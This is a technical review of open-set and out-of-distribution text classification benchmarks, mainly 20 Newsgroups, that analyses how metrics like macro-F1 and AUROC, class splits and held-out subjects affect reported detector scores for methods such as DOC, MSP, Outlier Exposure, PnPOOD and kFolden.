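DOC's score rises from 82.3 to 86.2 as the number of known groups grows, but this doesn't mean it became better at rejection. The scores of two very simple systems show how much the test changes.

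If 5 of 20 equal-sized groups are known, a system that rejects every post has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.857 on the rejection class. Its F1 on each known group is 0, so its mean F1 over the six classes is 0.857/6, or 14.3%.

Now take a system that never rejects but makes no other mistake, and suppose that it spreads the held-out posts evenly over the known groups. Each known group receives its own posts and three times as many from held-out groups. Its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.4. With rejection at 0, the mean is 5 × 0.4/6, or 33.3%. With m of N equal classes known, this system scores

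m/(m + 1) × 2m/(N + m).

| Known groups | Held-out share of test posts | Weight of rejection in the score | Rejects everything | Never rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 1/6 | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 50% | 1/11 | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| 15 | 25% | 1/16 | 2.5% | 80.4% |

With 5 known groups, a system has to reject well to get a good score, but with 15, a system that never rejects can score 80.4% if it sorts the known posts perfectly. That is more than cbsSVM's 72.0% and within 6 points of DOC. If the system happened to put all the held-out posts into one known group, only that group's score would suffer, and the overall score would reach 89.3%, above DOC. No real classifier sorts known posts perfectly, but these figures show that when 75% of the classes are known, readers can learn little about rejection from the overall score unless the study reports the F1 for rejection separately.

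Some of the published scores are close to these extremes. One of Fei and Liu's baselines, a one-class SVM with a further calibration step, scored exactly 14.3% with 5 known groups, so it probably rejected nearly everything. OpenMax's scores of 35.7%, 59.9% and 76.2% are within about 4 points of the scores of the system that never rejects, probably because OpenMax, with its default tail size, accepted most of the held-out posts.

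A later experiment on images supports this explanation. Shu, Xu and Liu (2018), in *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification*, trained on 6 of the 10 handwritten digits and reported the rejection rate separately. OpenMax with a tail size of 20 had a macro-F1 of 68% but rejected only 2.6% of the held-out digits. A tail size of 1,000, chosen on validation data, raised that share to 4.3%.

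On a larger set of handwritten characters, with 33 known and 10 held-out classes, the tuned OpenMax rejected 24% of the held-out characters and a network based on DOC rejected 47%. Their macro-F1 scores were 80% and 83%. Macro-F1 weights rejection as just one of 34 classes, so rejecting about twice as many held-out characters barely changed the score.

An alternative is to weight each class's F1 by its number of test documents. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018), from the same research group, adds this weighted F1 because macro-F1 gives rejection too little importance when few classes are known. It tests on descriptions of products from 100 Amazon categories. With 25 categories known, fitted thresholds raised DOC's macro-F1 from 55% to 77% and its weighted F1 from 53% to 86%. But weighted F1 gives rejection too much importance when few classes are known.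 With 5 of 20 equal groups known, a system that rejects every post would get a weighted F1 of 64%.

Scheirer and colleagues offer a measure of how open a test is, which Fei and Liu tried as one way of setting thresholds for some of their baselines. When the system has to recognise all the classes it trained on, openness is

1 − √(2m/(N + m)).

The 20 Newsgroups tests have an openness of 37%, 18% and 7%. The openness formula uses only the numbers of classes, so holding out both hardware groups gives the same openness as holding out one hardware group and the hockey group.

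### Baselines with knowledge of the test

Several of Fei and Liu's baselines needed a threshold that depends on how many unknown classes to expect. Fei and Liu set it from the actual proportion of unseen classes in the test because this worked better than using openness, but no operator would know that proportion in advance. Another baseline, ExploratoryEM, used the unlabeled test documents during training.

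cbsSVM's competitors had these advantages, which makes its results more impressive. It had the best score in 23 of the 28 combinations of dataset, number of test classes and percentage of classes known, but its lead was sometimes narrow. With 5 of 20 newsgroups known, it scored 59.3%, while two of the baselines that were given the proportion of unseen classes each scored 56.3%.

cbsSVM failed badly in a smaller test on 10 newsgroups, where "25%" meant 2 known groups after rounding down. It scored 41.7%, while the slab method of Scheirer and colleagues scored 67.8% with its default settings. Fei and Liu found that cbsSVM was accepting far too many held-out posts, and they looked for the cause by changing which groups were known.

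### Easy and hard draws

They kept comp.windows.x as one of the two known groups and varied the other. The table shows the result for posts from the eight remaining groups.

| Second known group | Held-out posts rejected | F1 for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| rec.autos | 16% | 0.28 |
| rec.motorcycles | 17% | 0.29 |
| misc.forsale | 20% | 0.33 |
| comp.sys.mac.hardware | 36% | 0.52 |
| comp.graphics | 48% | 0.64 |
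| comp.os.ms-windows.misc | 51% | 0.67 |

The same method on the same ten groups rejected either a sixth or half of the held-out posts, depending on which group was known alongside comp.windows.x. Fei and Liu explain that a similar second group forces the method to draw a tight ball around comp.windows.x, whereas a distant one such as rec.autos allows a loose ball that includes other computer posts.

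Changing the second group also changes what the system has to reject. When comp.os.ms-windows.misc is known, the held-out posts no longer include its posts, which would be some of the hardest to detect. But swapping rec.autos for comp.os.ms-windows.misc replaces only one of eight held-out groups, which could change the share of rejected posts by about 12 points at most if the system treated the other seven as before. The actual change was 35 points, so most of it must come from a change in the system's decision boundary.

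A second series, with rec.motorcycles fixed, had a similar range. The F1 for rejection was 0.29 with comp.windows.x as the second group and 0.63 with rec.autos. Similarity doesn't explain every case, since alt.atheism gave 0.50 despite having little to do with motorcycles. The effect is probably smaller with 5 or more known groups, because a class is then more likely to have a close neighbour among them.

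Neither Fei and Liu nor Shu and colleagues reports a standard deviation or a range across their ten draws. In 39% of the 15,504 ways to choose 5 groups out of 20, one of the two hardware groups is known and the other is held out. Ten draws would include about four such cases on average, but could easily include two or six. The studies describe the 20 groups as "non-overlapping", which is true of the labels but not of the subjects, and an average over ten draws doesn't show how much the overlap affects the results.

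Prakhya, Venkataram and Kalita (2017), in *Open Set Text Classification using Convolutional Neural Networks*, acknowledge the problem more directly, writing that performance "largely depends" on which unknown classes appear in the test, especially when classes are not completely exclusive. Their system combines two variants of OpenMax with an outlier detector. On 20 Newsgroups it scored 66.8%, 68.6% and 68.5%, each averaged over five partitions and again reported without a spread. The first figure is far above the 35.7% that Shu and colleagues obtained with OpenMax, which suggests that Shu and colleagues' settings, rather than the general approach, caused the low score.

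*Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* reports standard deviations, which are only about 0.4 points for DOC with 25 known categories. They come from ten random starting points for the network with the classes unchanged, so they measure how much the results vary with training but not with the choice of classes.

Yu, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Open-Category Classification by Adversarial Sample Generation*, compared methods separately on each of 20 draws of 5 known newsgroups. They ran each method ten times per draw and counted a win only when a statistical test found a significant difference. Their own method generates artificial examples just outside each known class and trains on them as stand-ins for new classes. It beat an ordinary SVM with a rejection option on 16 draws, tied on 3 and lost on 1.

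This kind of comparison controls for the difficulty of a draw, because both methods are tested on the same known and held-out groups. It also shows when a ranking depends on the draw. A method that rejects posts too far from every class centre beat the slab method on 9 of the 20 draws, tied on 8 and lost on 3. Testing on only one of those three draws would have reversed the ranking.

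## One fixed split, other datasets, or every class in turn: Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) and the reply of Ahmed and Courville (2019)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested their MSP baseline on a single split of 20 Newsgroups, with 15 groups known and 5 held out, while Fei and Liu, in the same year, averaged over ten draws of known classes. Hendrycks and others later trained on all 20 groups and took their OOD texts from other datasets, where detectors scored much higher. Working on images, Ahmed and Courville (2019) argued that tests using other datasets are too easy and measure the wrong thing, and that experimenters should instead hold out every class in turn.

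### Fifteen groups against five

Hendrycks and Gimpel used a linear classifier that represented each word by 30 numbers. It misclassified 7.3% of the test posts from known groups. They ran the same test on two collections of Reuters news stories, using a small neural network that ignored word order. They held out two of the eight subjects in Reuters 8, which has nearly 8,000 stories, and 12 of the 52 subjects in Reuters 52, which has slightly over 9,000.

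| | 15/5 newsgroups | 6/2 Reuters subjects | 40/12 Reuters subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 75% | 92% | 95% |
| AUPR, held-out documents positive | 45% | 56% | 60% |
| The same for a guessing detector | 16% | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Mean MSP, held-out documents | 65% | 72% | 47% |
| Mean MSP, misclassified known documents | 53% | 77% | 62% |

In the newsgroup test, a known post scored higher than a held-out one in three of every four pairs. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, which they call debatable, this result is fair and anything above 90% is excellent. AUPR for the held-out newsgroups was about three times the guessing level, compared with 12 and 8 times for the two Reuters tests.

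A classifier that was completely uncertain about a post would give each of the 15 groups a probability of about 7%. On held-out posts, the top group received 65% on average, compared with 53% on known posts that the classifier got wrong. MSP was therefore better at detecting the classifier's mistakes (an AUROC of 89%) than at detecting new subjects. On Reuters, MSP detected new subjects slightly better than mistakes. A likely reason for the newsgroup result is that a misclassified post often falls between two known groups, which then share the probability, while a held-out post may resemble only one known group.

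The gap of about 20 points between the newsgroups and Reuters is hard to interpret because the subjects, the classifiers and the number of held-out classes all differ. With only one split per collection, we also can't separate the difficulty of the collection from that of the classes chosen. Hendrycks and Gimpel report that every AUROC differs from 50% with high statistical significance, but their test accounts for chance variation between documents, not for the variation from choosing a different five groups.

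### What the description leaves open

Hendrycks and Gimpel do not name the five groups in their paper, although the choice of groups can change the result greatly, as Fei and Liu's small test showed. Anyone who wants to repeat the test on the same groups would have to recover the list from the code notebooks Hendrycks and Gimpel released, last updated in December 2018.

The number of held-out posts is also unexplained. A guessing level of 16% means the test set had about one held-out post for every five known posts. Holding out five of 20 equal groups would give one for every three, or 25% of the test set. The groups are probably too similar in size for the choice of groups to explain the difference. If the test included all the known test posts, it used only about 57% of the expected number of held-out posts.

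The film-review test in the same paper has a similar mismatch. The paper describes 25,000 known reviews and 500 product reviews, which would put the guessing level at 2%, but the results list 11%. Neither discrepancy need affect AUROC, provided that any missing documents were a random selection. AUPR depends on the proportion of out-of-distribution documents, so the 45% is not comparable with a figure from a test in which held-out posts make up a quarter of the total.

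Hendrycks and Gimpel also do not specify whether the known side of the newsgroup test included misclassified posts. At the start of their experiments, they define the known side as correctly classified test examples, but they use all test examples in the image and film-review tests. Excluding misclassified posts makes detection look better, because these posts tend to have a low MSP. In practice, an operator could not exclude them without knowing the right labels.

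Excluding misclassified known posts would have a limited effect on AUROC. If the 75% covers only correctly classified posts, adding the misclassified 7.3% would lower it by at most 5.5 points, or by about 2.6 points if a misclassified known post outscored a held-out one 40% of the time. The exclusion also cannot explain the 16%, because removing known posts would raise the expected held-out share from 25% to about 26%.

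### All 20 groups known

Hendrycks and Gimpel also took OOD texts from other datasets. They trained a classifier to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, then tested it separately on product reviews and on snippets from professional film critics. AUROC was 95% for the product reviews and 94% for the snippets, about 20 points higher than for the held-out newsgroups.

The critics' snippets are mainly a case of background shift, because one of the two labels still fits each snippet. The test still counts accepting them as a detection failure.

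At the end of the paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest using IMDB, tweets and two image collections for a basic demonstration of any new detector. They do not list 20 Newsgroups or Reuters. They add that later studies need not use the same datasets, so researchers were under little pressure to repeat the 15/5 split or settle the questions about it.

Two years later Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained on all 20 newsgroups and drew the OOD texts from elsewhere. Their method, Outlier Exposure, teaches a classifier to be undecided about unfamiliar text by showing it examples of such text. They first trained a GRU, a neural network that reads words in order, to sort newsgroup posts. They then continued its training on newsgroup posts and Wikipedia sentences together, minimising

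E[−log f_y(x)] + λ E[H(U; f(x′))].

The first term is the usual penalty for giving a low probability f_y(x) to the correct group y of a post x. The second term applies to a Wikipedia sentence x′, which has no correct group. H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the classifier's output, or −(1/K) Σ log f_k(x′) for K known classes. It is lowest when every group gets the same probability. With 20 groups, that is 5% each, and H is 3.0. If one group gets 81% and the others 1% each, H rises to 4.4. The factor λ sets the weight of the second term and was 1 for text.

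The detection score is still MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues continued training to lower MSP for the Wikipedia sentences, hoping that it would also fall for other kinds of unfamiliar text. They tested on datasets they had not used for training or tuning. Across ten OOD datasets, Outlier Exposure raised average AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7%. When the detector caught 90% of the OOD texts, the share of newsgroup posts it wrongly flagged fell from 42.4% to 4.9%.

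Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, changed the training objective. Their method, OECC, penalises the sum of the absolute differences between each probability and 1/K on the Wikipedia sentences. A second term pulls the average MSP on the training posts towards the classifier's training accuracy, which discourages overconfidence. The table gives their AUROC percentages for both methods, with 20 Newsgroups as the known data.

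| OOD dataset | Type of text | Outlier Exposure | OECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Sentence pairs for a reasoning task | 95.1 | 97.1 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 93.5 | 98.2 |
| Multi30K | Descriptions of images | 97.3 | 99.4 |
| WMT16 | Sentences for translation | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 97.8 | 99.6 |
| English Web Treebank | Questions and answers | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| | Emails | 99.2 | 99.9 |
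| | Newsgroup posts | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| | Reviews | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| | Weblogs | 98.5 | 99.4 |
| Average | | 97.7 | 99.2 |

These scores leave almost no room for improvement. HyperAI's leaderboard *Out Of Distribution Detection On 20* lists 99.6% for a later method. The table doesn't show how either method would do with five newsgroups held out.

In the most revealing row, both methods separate newsgroup posts from 20 Newsgroups almost perfectly, even though the posts come from the same kind of forum. Some of the posts are presumably on subjects outside the 20 groups. But a detector that responded only to subject should accept any about religion, politics or computers, and if there were many of these, AUROC would fall well below 99%. The result suggests that the detector picks up some other difference between the two collections, such as the age or length of the texts or how they were prepared.

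Hendrycks and colleagues ran into a related problem during training. If the Wikipedia text differs superficially from the newsgroup posts, the network can satisfy the objective through "easy-to-learn cues" and becomes a weaker detector. They therefore processed the Wikipedia text to make it more like the known data, and detection improved significantly.

The newsgroup experiments may no longer be exactly repeatable. The PyTorch-OOD documentation's benchmark page, *Newsgroups 20*, states that the original results cannot be reproduced because the dictionaries that turned words into numbers are unavailable. The page attributes its GRU to the baseline paper, but Hendrycks and Gimpel used a linear classifier for this dataset. The GRU matches the model in Outlier Exposure, so the missing dictionaries probably come from that study.

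In PyTorch-OOD's own run, with three other datasets as OOD, MSP had an average AUROC of 80.5%. This is close to the 82.7% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for MSP, though with different OOD datasets. The energy score, based on log Σ exp(z_k), reached 88.4% with the same network. MSP depends only on the differences between the z values, so it can be high even when all of them are low, while the energy score also reflects their overall level. PyTorch-OOD has no test with held-out newsgroups, so it is unclear whether energy would keep its 8-point lead there.

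The code for this run replaces every word that does not occur in the newsgroup training posts with the number 0, and it fills the empty space in front of short texts with the same number. A one-line image description with a few unfamiliar words therefore reaches the network mostly as zeros if it shares a batch with longer texts, which could affect its score whatever its subject.

### Ahmed and Courville's objection

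Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should respond to changes in meaning, and that the task determines which changes count. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still label the bed correctly despite the odd surroundings. A detector that flags the bed in the second case is relying on the backgrounds common in the training photographs, which are not part of what makes something a bed.

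Benchmarks that use other datasets mix the two kinds of change. A typical benchmark trains a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and uses photographs of scenes or house numbers as OOD data. These photographs show new things, but they also differ in colour, texture and how they were collected and cropped. Some OOD datasets also contain CIFAR-10 classes. Tiny ImageNet, a common choice, includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds.

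To show how easy such tests are, Ahmed and Courville built a detector that uses no information about objects. It learns the typical colour values of single pixels in CIFAR-10 and flags images whose pixels are unusual. Its average precision, which they used to approximate AUPR, was between 97% and 99.8% on four of five standard OOD datasets, but only 58% on the fifth, which consists mostly of patches with uniform colour and texture. On that dataset, a simple measure of how many edges an image contains reached about 87.5%.

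They then ran a held-out-class test of the pixel detector on CIFAR-10, and it scored an average precision of 11.2%. Guessing would score 10%, since one of ten equal-sized classes was held out. The detector lost nearly all its ability when the new images came from the same collection as the known ones.

This experiment proves that a detector can pass the standard tests without recognising anything. It doesn't prove that published detectors work that way, since a detector that does recognise what is in the images could also score 99%. Papadopoulos and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, also from images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 in image size and general style but has different classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 75.7% on CIFAR-10 and between 83% and 97% on seven other sources, including random noise. The score was lowest on the dataset with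 the fewest superficial differences, as we would expect from Ahmed and Courville's argument. However, some classes in the two collections are similar, which may also have lowered the score.

Ahmed and Courville also consider Outlier Exposure limited because it relies on a second dataset to stand in for anomalies. In the applications they have in mind, such as a tool that identifies species from naturalists' photographs, nobody has examples of the unknown species in advance. The tool should send an unfamiliar specimen to an expert instead of labeling it as a known species.

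### Ten classes, ten results

Ahmed and Courville propose instead to train one classifier for each class in the dataset, leaving out that class. On CIFAR-10 they did this three times per class. The table gives the average results in percent, with held-out images as the positives. The networks in the last column were also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, which they hoped would make the classifier attend to whole objects.

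| Held-out class | Average precision, MSP | Accuracy on known classes | Average precision with the extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 14 | 95.8 | 17 |
| Dog | 25 | 96.6 | 32 |
| Truck | 27 | 96.0 | 29 |
| Ship | 28 | 95.7 | 29 |
| Horse | 36 | 95.6 | 40 |
| Cat | 38 | 97.1 | 53 |
| Frog | 41 | 95.7 | 52 |
| Airplane | 43 | 96.0 | 47 |
| Bird | 47 | 95.9 | 51 |
| Deer | 49 | 95.9 | 50 |

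MSP scored only a little above random guessing when automobiles were held out, but nearly five times the guessing level when deer were. Accuracy on the known classes stayed between 95.6% and 97.1% whichever class was held out, so this difference was not visible in the accuracy figures. The choice of class also affected the score far more than random variation in training did. The three runs for each class usually differed by about one point, while the standard deviation across the ten classes is about 11 points.

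Similarity between classes explains part of the pattern. When automobiles were held out, trucks were still among the known classes, and when dogs were held out, cats were. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because it is symmetric and the scores are not. Detection was 13 points better with trucks held out than with automobiles held out, and the gap between cats and dogs was the same size. If text behaves the same way, alt.atheism could be hard to detect when talk.religion.misc is known, while talk.religion.misc could be easier to detect when alt.atheism is known.

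The table also shows that the measured gain depends on which class is held out. Across all ten classes, the extra task raised mean average precision from 35% to 40%, but the gain would have been 15 points with only cats held out and about one point with only ships or only deer. With three randomly chosen classes, the mean for MSP would still typically differ from the ten-class mean by about 5 points, which is as large as the improvement being measured. Testing both methods on the same three classes would cancel some of this error.

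The choice of held-out class can also change which method ranks higher. On STL-10, another image collection with ten classes, Ahmed and Courville compared MSP with ODIN, which flattens the softmax probabilities and slightly alters each image before scoring it. ODIN was 4 points ahead of MSP with airplanes held out and 1 point behind with trucks held out.

Higher accuracy did not reliably bring better detection either. When Ahmed and Courville covered a random square near the centre of each training image, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 96.0% to 96.3%, while average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%, a drop within the variation between runs.

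### Against the fixed split and the one-class test

Ahmed and Courville reject a fixed split because each class has its own incidental features. In the photographs they collected for a harder benchmark, race cars are usually on race tracks, and ringneck snakes, being small, are most often in someone's hand. A detector can flag a held-out ringneck snake because of the hand. If a fixed split includes several classes like this, it favours methods that exploit such features over methods that recognise the object itself. When every class is held out in turn, each class's incidental features affect only one result among many.

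That benchmark consists of closely related classes from ImageNet, a large image collection: 12 hounds, 10 kinds of car, 9 snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi. Detection was weak for most of them. For the spiders, average precision was 21%, compared with 17% for guessing. For one spider species it was 13%. The nearest counterpart in 20 Newsgroups would be to train on four of the five computer groups and hold out the fifth.

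Ahmed and Courville also discourage the one-class setting, which some tests on 20 Newsgroups use with a family of related groups as the normal class. One reason is that this setting ignores the original classification task. A dataset with ten labelled classes is meant for training a system to tell them apart, and what matters in use is whether that system can detect an eleventh. The other reason is that people who really have only one normal class usually worry about subtle departures from it. The moderators of a hockey forum, for example, might want to find posts that only pretend to be about hockey, and would learn little from a test whose anomalies are about cryptography and religion.

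### Holding out each newsgroup

The CIFAR-10 figures don't apply directly to text, since they depend on photographs and image networks. Fei and Liu's results suggest that the choice of classes matters at least as much for newsgroups, although Fei and Liu varied the known groups and measured rejection at a fixed threshold. The argument against using other datasets as the out-of-distribution examples applies to text with little change.

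Some accidental features belong to one group, such as the circuit drawings that people posted to sci.electronics, and holding out every group in turn limits their influence. Others, such as the names of regular authors, probably favour the detector whichever group is held out. Averaging over all 20 groups would not remove this advantage, so an experimenter would still have to strip names and addresses from the posts.

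Holding out each newsgroup in turn requires 20 rounds of training, which takes little compute for a linear classifier but a lot for a large neural network. It also tests only one kind of novelty. The other 19 groups stay in the training data, including any closely related to the held-out one, so a classifier can always mistake a post about PC hardware for one about Macs. The average over the 20 rounds would measure how well a detector notices one new group among familiar ones, and would probably understate its performance on an entirely new subject.

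Another design would divide the 20 groups into four sets of five and hold out each set in turn. This would hold out every group once in only four rounds of training, with the same proportions as the 15/5 test. The result would still depend on which related groups share a set.

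## Whole subjects held out: one newsgroup family against the rest

When an experimenter holds out newsgroups one at a time or in sets of five, closely related groups can be split between the known and held-out classes. Holding out a whole subject prevents this. For example, if all five computer groups are known and all three politics groups are held out, the detector never has to classify posts about PC hardware as known and posts about Mac hardware as new.

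### Merging 20 groups into six subjects

The first parts of the newsgroup names form seven families: alt, comp, misc, rec, sci, soc and talk. Merging the groups into these families as they stand works badly, because it splits religion across three of them (alt.atheism, soc.religion.christian and talk.religion.misc) and puts talk.religion.misc with the politics groups.

*PnPOOD* (Rawat, Hebbalaguppe and Vig, 2021) and *kFolden* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead merge the newsgroups into six subjects: computers, recreation, science, politics, religion and advertisements. *PnPOOD* calls recreation "sports", although two of its four newsgroups are about cars and motorcycles.

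Merging newsgroups by subject keeps closely related groups together, but some subjects still overlap. The sci.electronics group counts as science but resembles the computer groups, and people use misc.forsale to sell computers and cars.

Merging also changes the classifier's task, which can make detection harder. A classifier trained only on the five computer groups will often be unsure which of them a post belongs to, and that uncertainty causes false alarms. Training on several subjects with one label each can avoid this, because the classifier no longer has to tell PC posts from Mac posts.

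### One subject as the normal class

In the one-class setting, the training data are posts on a single subject, without group labels. There is no classifier to produce an MSP, so the detector needs another score.

*Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text* (Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2019) introduced CVDD, a method that uses pre-trained word vectors to summarise each post several times, weighting different words each time. For each kind of summary, it learns a typical vector from the normal posts. A new post's anomaly score is the average distance between its summaries and the corresponding typical vectors.

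*DATE* (Manolache, Brad and Burceanu, 2021) trains a network on normal posts in which some words have been replaced. The network learns to predict which words were replaced and which of a fixed set of patterns determined their positions. At test time it receives unaltered posts, and it should recognise the words as original when the subject is familiar. In a post on a new subject, many words resemble replacements, so the post gets a high anomaly score.

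The table gives AUROC in percent with each subject in turn as the normal class and the other five as anomalies.

| Normal subject | CVDD | DATE |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 74.0 | 92.1 |
| Recreation | 60.6 | 83.4 |
| Science | 58.2 | 69.7 |
| Advertisements | 75.7 | 86.0 |
| Politics | 71.5 | 81.9 |
| Religion | 78.1 | 86.1 |
| Average | 69.7 | 83.2 |

Scores vary by 20 points for CVDD and 22 for DATE depending on which subject is normal, more than the average difference of 13.5 points between the methods. Science is the hardest subject for both. Its four groups cover cryptography, electronics, medicine and space, so a detector that accepts all of them must accept a wide vocabulary, which will also cover many posts on other subjects. DATE's advantage over CVDD ranges from 8 points with religion as the normal class to 23 with recreation.

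Ahmed and Courville object to such tests because people who have only one normal class in practice usually worry about subtle departures from it. In *A Robust Autoencoder Ensemble-Based Approach for Anomaly Detection in Text*, Pantin and Marsala (2024) distinguish independent anomalies, which come from a different parent topic than the normal data, from the subtler contextual anomalies, which share its parent topic. If hockey is normal, a post about Christianity is an independent anomaly and a post about baseball is a contextual one. When a whole subject is normal, every anomaly must be independent, so the figures for CVDD and DATE don't measure how well those methods detect contextual anomalies.

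*NLP-ADBench* (2025) compares 19 anomaly detectors on eight text datasets. No detector was best on all eight. Standard detectors that took their input from large pre-trained language models generally beat end-to-end methods designed for text, such as CVDD and DATE.

### Computers, sports and politics in PnPOOD

Rawat and colleagues keep the group labels and train a classifier to sort posts into the groups within one subject, such as the five computer groups. They then test whether it can detect posts from another subject. Their method, PnPOOD, generates out-of-distribution text for training.

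1. Take the first two words of a random known post.
2. Let GPT-2, a language model, continue them, while a steering technique pushes the text towards words from another subject, such as "atom" and "biology".
3. Turn each generated text into a list of numbers with BERT, another language model, and measure its distance from the centre of the known posts.
4. Keep the texts that lie just beyond the distance that covers 95% of the known posts.
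5. Train the classifier to give every known group the same probability on these texts, and use MSP as the detection score.

The last step uses the same idea as Outlier Exposure, which used Wikipedia sentences. The first four steps are meant to produce text close to the known posts, where a detector most needs training examples. For comparison, Rawat and colleagues trained another classifier with real posts about science and religion in place of the generated text.

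#### Why they dropped misc.forsale

Reserving science and religion for training left four subjects for the test. Rawat and colleagues dropped the advertisements because that group "includes samples from other domains", which they describe as data leakage.

If the computer groups are the known classes and misc.forsale is held out, an advertisement for a disk drive counts as out-of-distribution even though it is about computers. A detector that accepts the advertisement because of its subject is scored as wrong. If misc.forsale were used as training outliers instead, the classifier would be trained to give uncertain predictions for text about disk drives. Its training data would also include advertisements for cars, although the "sports" groups it is later tested on include rec.autos.

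Only the last of these problems is leakage in the usual sense, where information about the test reaches the training data. Rawat and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier studies that took training outliers from a large collection of books, because some of them may cover the same subjects as the known data or the test.

Dropping one group doesn't remove all the overlap. The science posts used as outliers include sci.electronics, so when the computer groups are the known classes, the comparison classifier is trained to give uncertain predictions on posts about circuit boards and also to classify posts about PC hardware. Dropping the group also makes the test separate topics more cleanly than actual use does, since real messages often combine two subjects.

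#### The results

The table gives AUROC in percent for all six pairs. A 2023 comparison of detection methods later reused this split.

| Known subject | Held-out subject | MSP alone | With science and religion posts | PnPOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Sports | 62 | 90 | 92 |
| Computers | Politics | 63 | 92 | 93 |
| Sports | Computers | 63 | 82 | 89 |
| Sports | Politics | 61 | 82 | 87 |
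| Politics | Computers | 67 | 91 | 92 |
| Politics | Sports | 67 | 85 | 88 |

MSP alone did worse than the 75% that Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained with 15 known groups, even though no subject had groups on both the known and new sides. The classifiers were much weaker. The one for computers put only 46% of known posts in the right group, compared with over 90% for Hendrycks and Gimpel's, so many known posts probably had a low MSP. Low accuracy can't be the only cause, because the sports classifier was the most accurate of the three, at 73%, and detected new subjects no better than the others.

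Most of the improvement came from training on real posts about other subjects, which added between 18 and 29 points. Replacing them with generated text added another 1 to 7 points. The real posts come from the same collection as the test posts, so they share its headers, writing habits and period. Training a classifier to be undecided about seven other newsgroups therefore helps it considerably with the next unfamiliar one, but people building a system may have no such posts to train on.

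The scores also depend on which subject is known and which is held out. With real outlier posts, AUROC was 90% when computers were known and sports held out, but 82% the other way round. Ahmed and Courville found the same kind of asymmetry between classes of images.

The detectors still made many mistakes. When PnPOOD caught 90% of held-out posts, it wrongly flagged between 11% and 34% of known ones. The AUPR figures are harder to interpret. With held-out posts as the positives, MSP scored between 21% and 25%. Because the newsgroups are similar in size, guessing would have scored at least 38% if the test had included every post. Rawat and colleagues probably tested on only some of the held-out posts, but they do not say how many.

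Rawat and colleagues also print two posts about vehicles from the test with computers known and sports held out. The first describes a loose wire that caused a fault in a truck's headlights. Its MSP fell from 0.59 with the plain classifier to 0.19 with PnPOOD, as intended. The second is a reply about changing the springs on a truck, and it quotes a question from someone with an address at apple.com. Its MSP rose from 0.65 to 0.98, so PnPOOD made the error worse. They suspect that "apple" and ".com" misled the classifier. Merging subjects does not remove cues of this kind.

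### kFolden and the level of the topic tree

Li and colleagues' method, kFolden, uses no outside text and simulates a held-out-class test during training. With k known classes, it trains k sub-models, each with a different class removed from its list of possible answers. The removed class's documents stay in the training data, but the sub-model is trained to assign them equal probability across the remaining classes.

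Sub-model i minimises

L = Σ_{y≠i} CE(y, f_i(x)) + γ Σ_{y=i} KL(f_i(x), u).

The first sum is the usual cross-entropy loss over documents from the classes the sub-model can predict. The second sum covers documents from the removed class and penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the sub-model's probabilities f_i(x) and the uniform distribution u over the other k − 1 classes. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of this second sum.

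Suppose the known classes are hockey, motorcycles and medicine. One sub-model covers only motorcycles and medicine, and learns to give each a probability of 0.5 for a hockey post. The other two both include hockey. kFolden averages the three sub-models' probabilities, counting each one's removed class as zero. If every sub-model works perfectly, a hockey post gets (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 for hockey and 0.17 for each of the other classes. For a post about satellites, each sub-model should give both of its classes 0.5, so every class averages 0.33.

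The ideal top probability is (k − 1)/k for a known document and 1/k for a new one. The gap is wide when k is large, but training does not guarantee it. Each sub-model is trained to spread its probability evenly only on documents from one particular class, so it may still give one class a high probability when a document's subject was absent from all the training data.

#### How Li and colleagues built 20Newsgroups-6S

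To test kFolden, Li and colleagues made 20Newsgroups-6S, a version of the dataset that labels every post with one of six broad subjects. They took the known posts from 11 newsgroups and the out-of-distribution posts from the other nine. They trained the classifier on 5,600 posts and tested it on 800 known and 800 out-of-distribution posts.

Here the 11 known groups and the nine others mostly share subjects, unlike in PnPOOD, where the two sides of the test have different subjects. For example, Mac hardware might be among the known groups and PC hardware among the others, with both labelled "computers".

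Li and colleagues give inconsistent label counts. They list six labels on each side, but the advertisements form a single newsgroup, so if that group is on one side only, the other side can have at most five.

Li and colleagues describe the dataset as an example of non-semantic shift, and the data page *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Benchmarks For Text Classification* lists it under the same heading. They use this term when the new documents come from different sub-categories of the same broader category, as when a model trained on texts about real cars receives texts about toy cars. The set of labels stays the same, as with background shift, but the topic changes rather than the style or source.

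The name depends on what counts as a class. The table uses the example of a new post about PC hardware when the only hardware group in the training data is about Mac hardware.

| What counts as a class | Does a known label fit? | Name of the shift | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newsgroup | No | Semantic | Flag the post |
| The broad subject | Yes, "computers" | Non-semantic | Accept it and label it "computers" |

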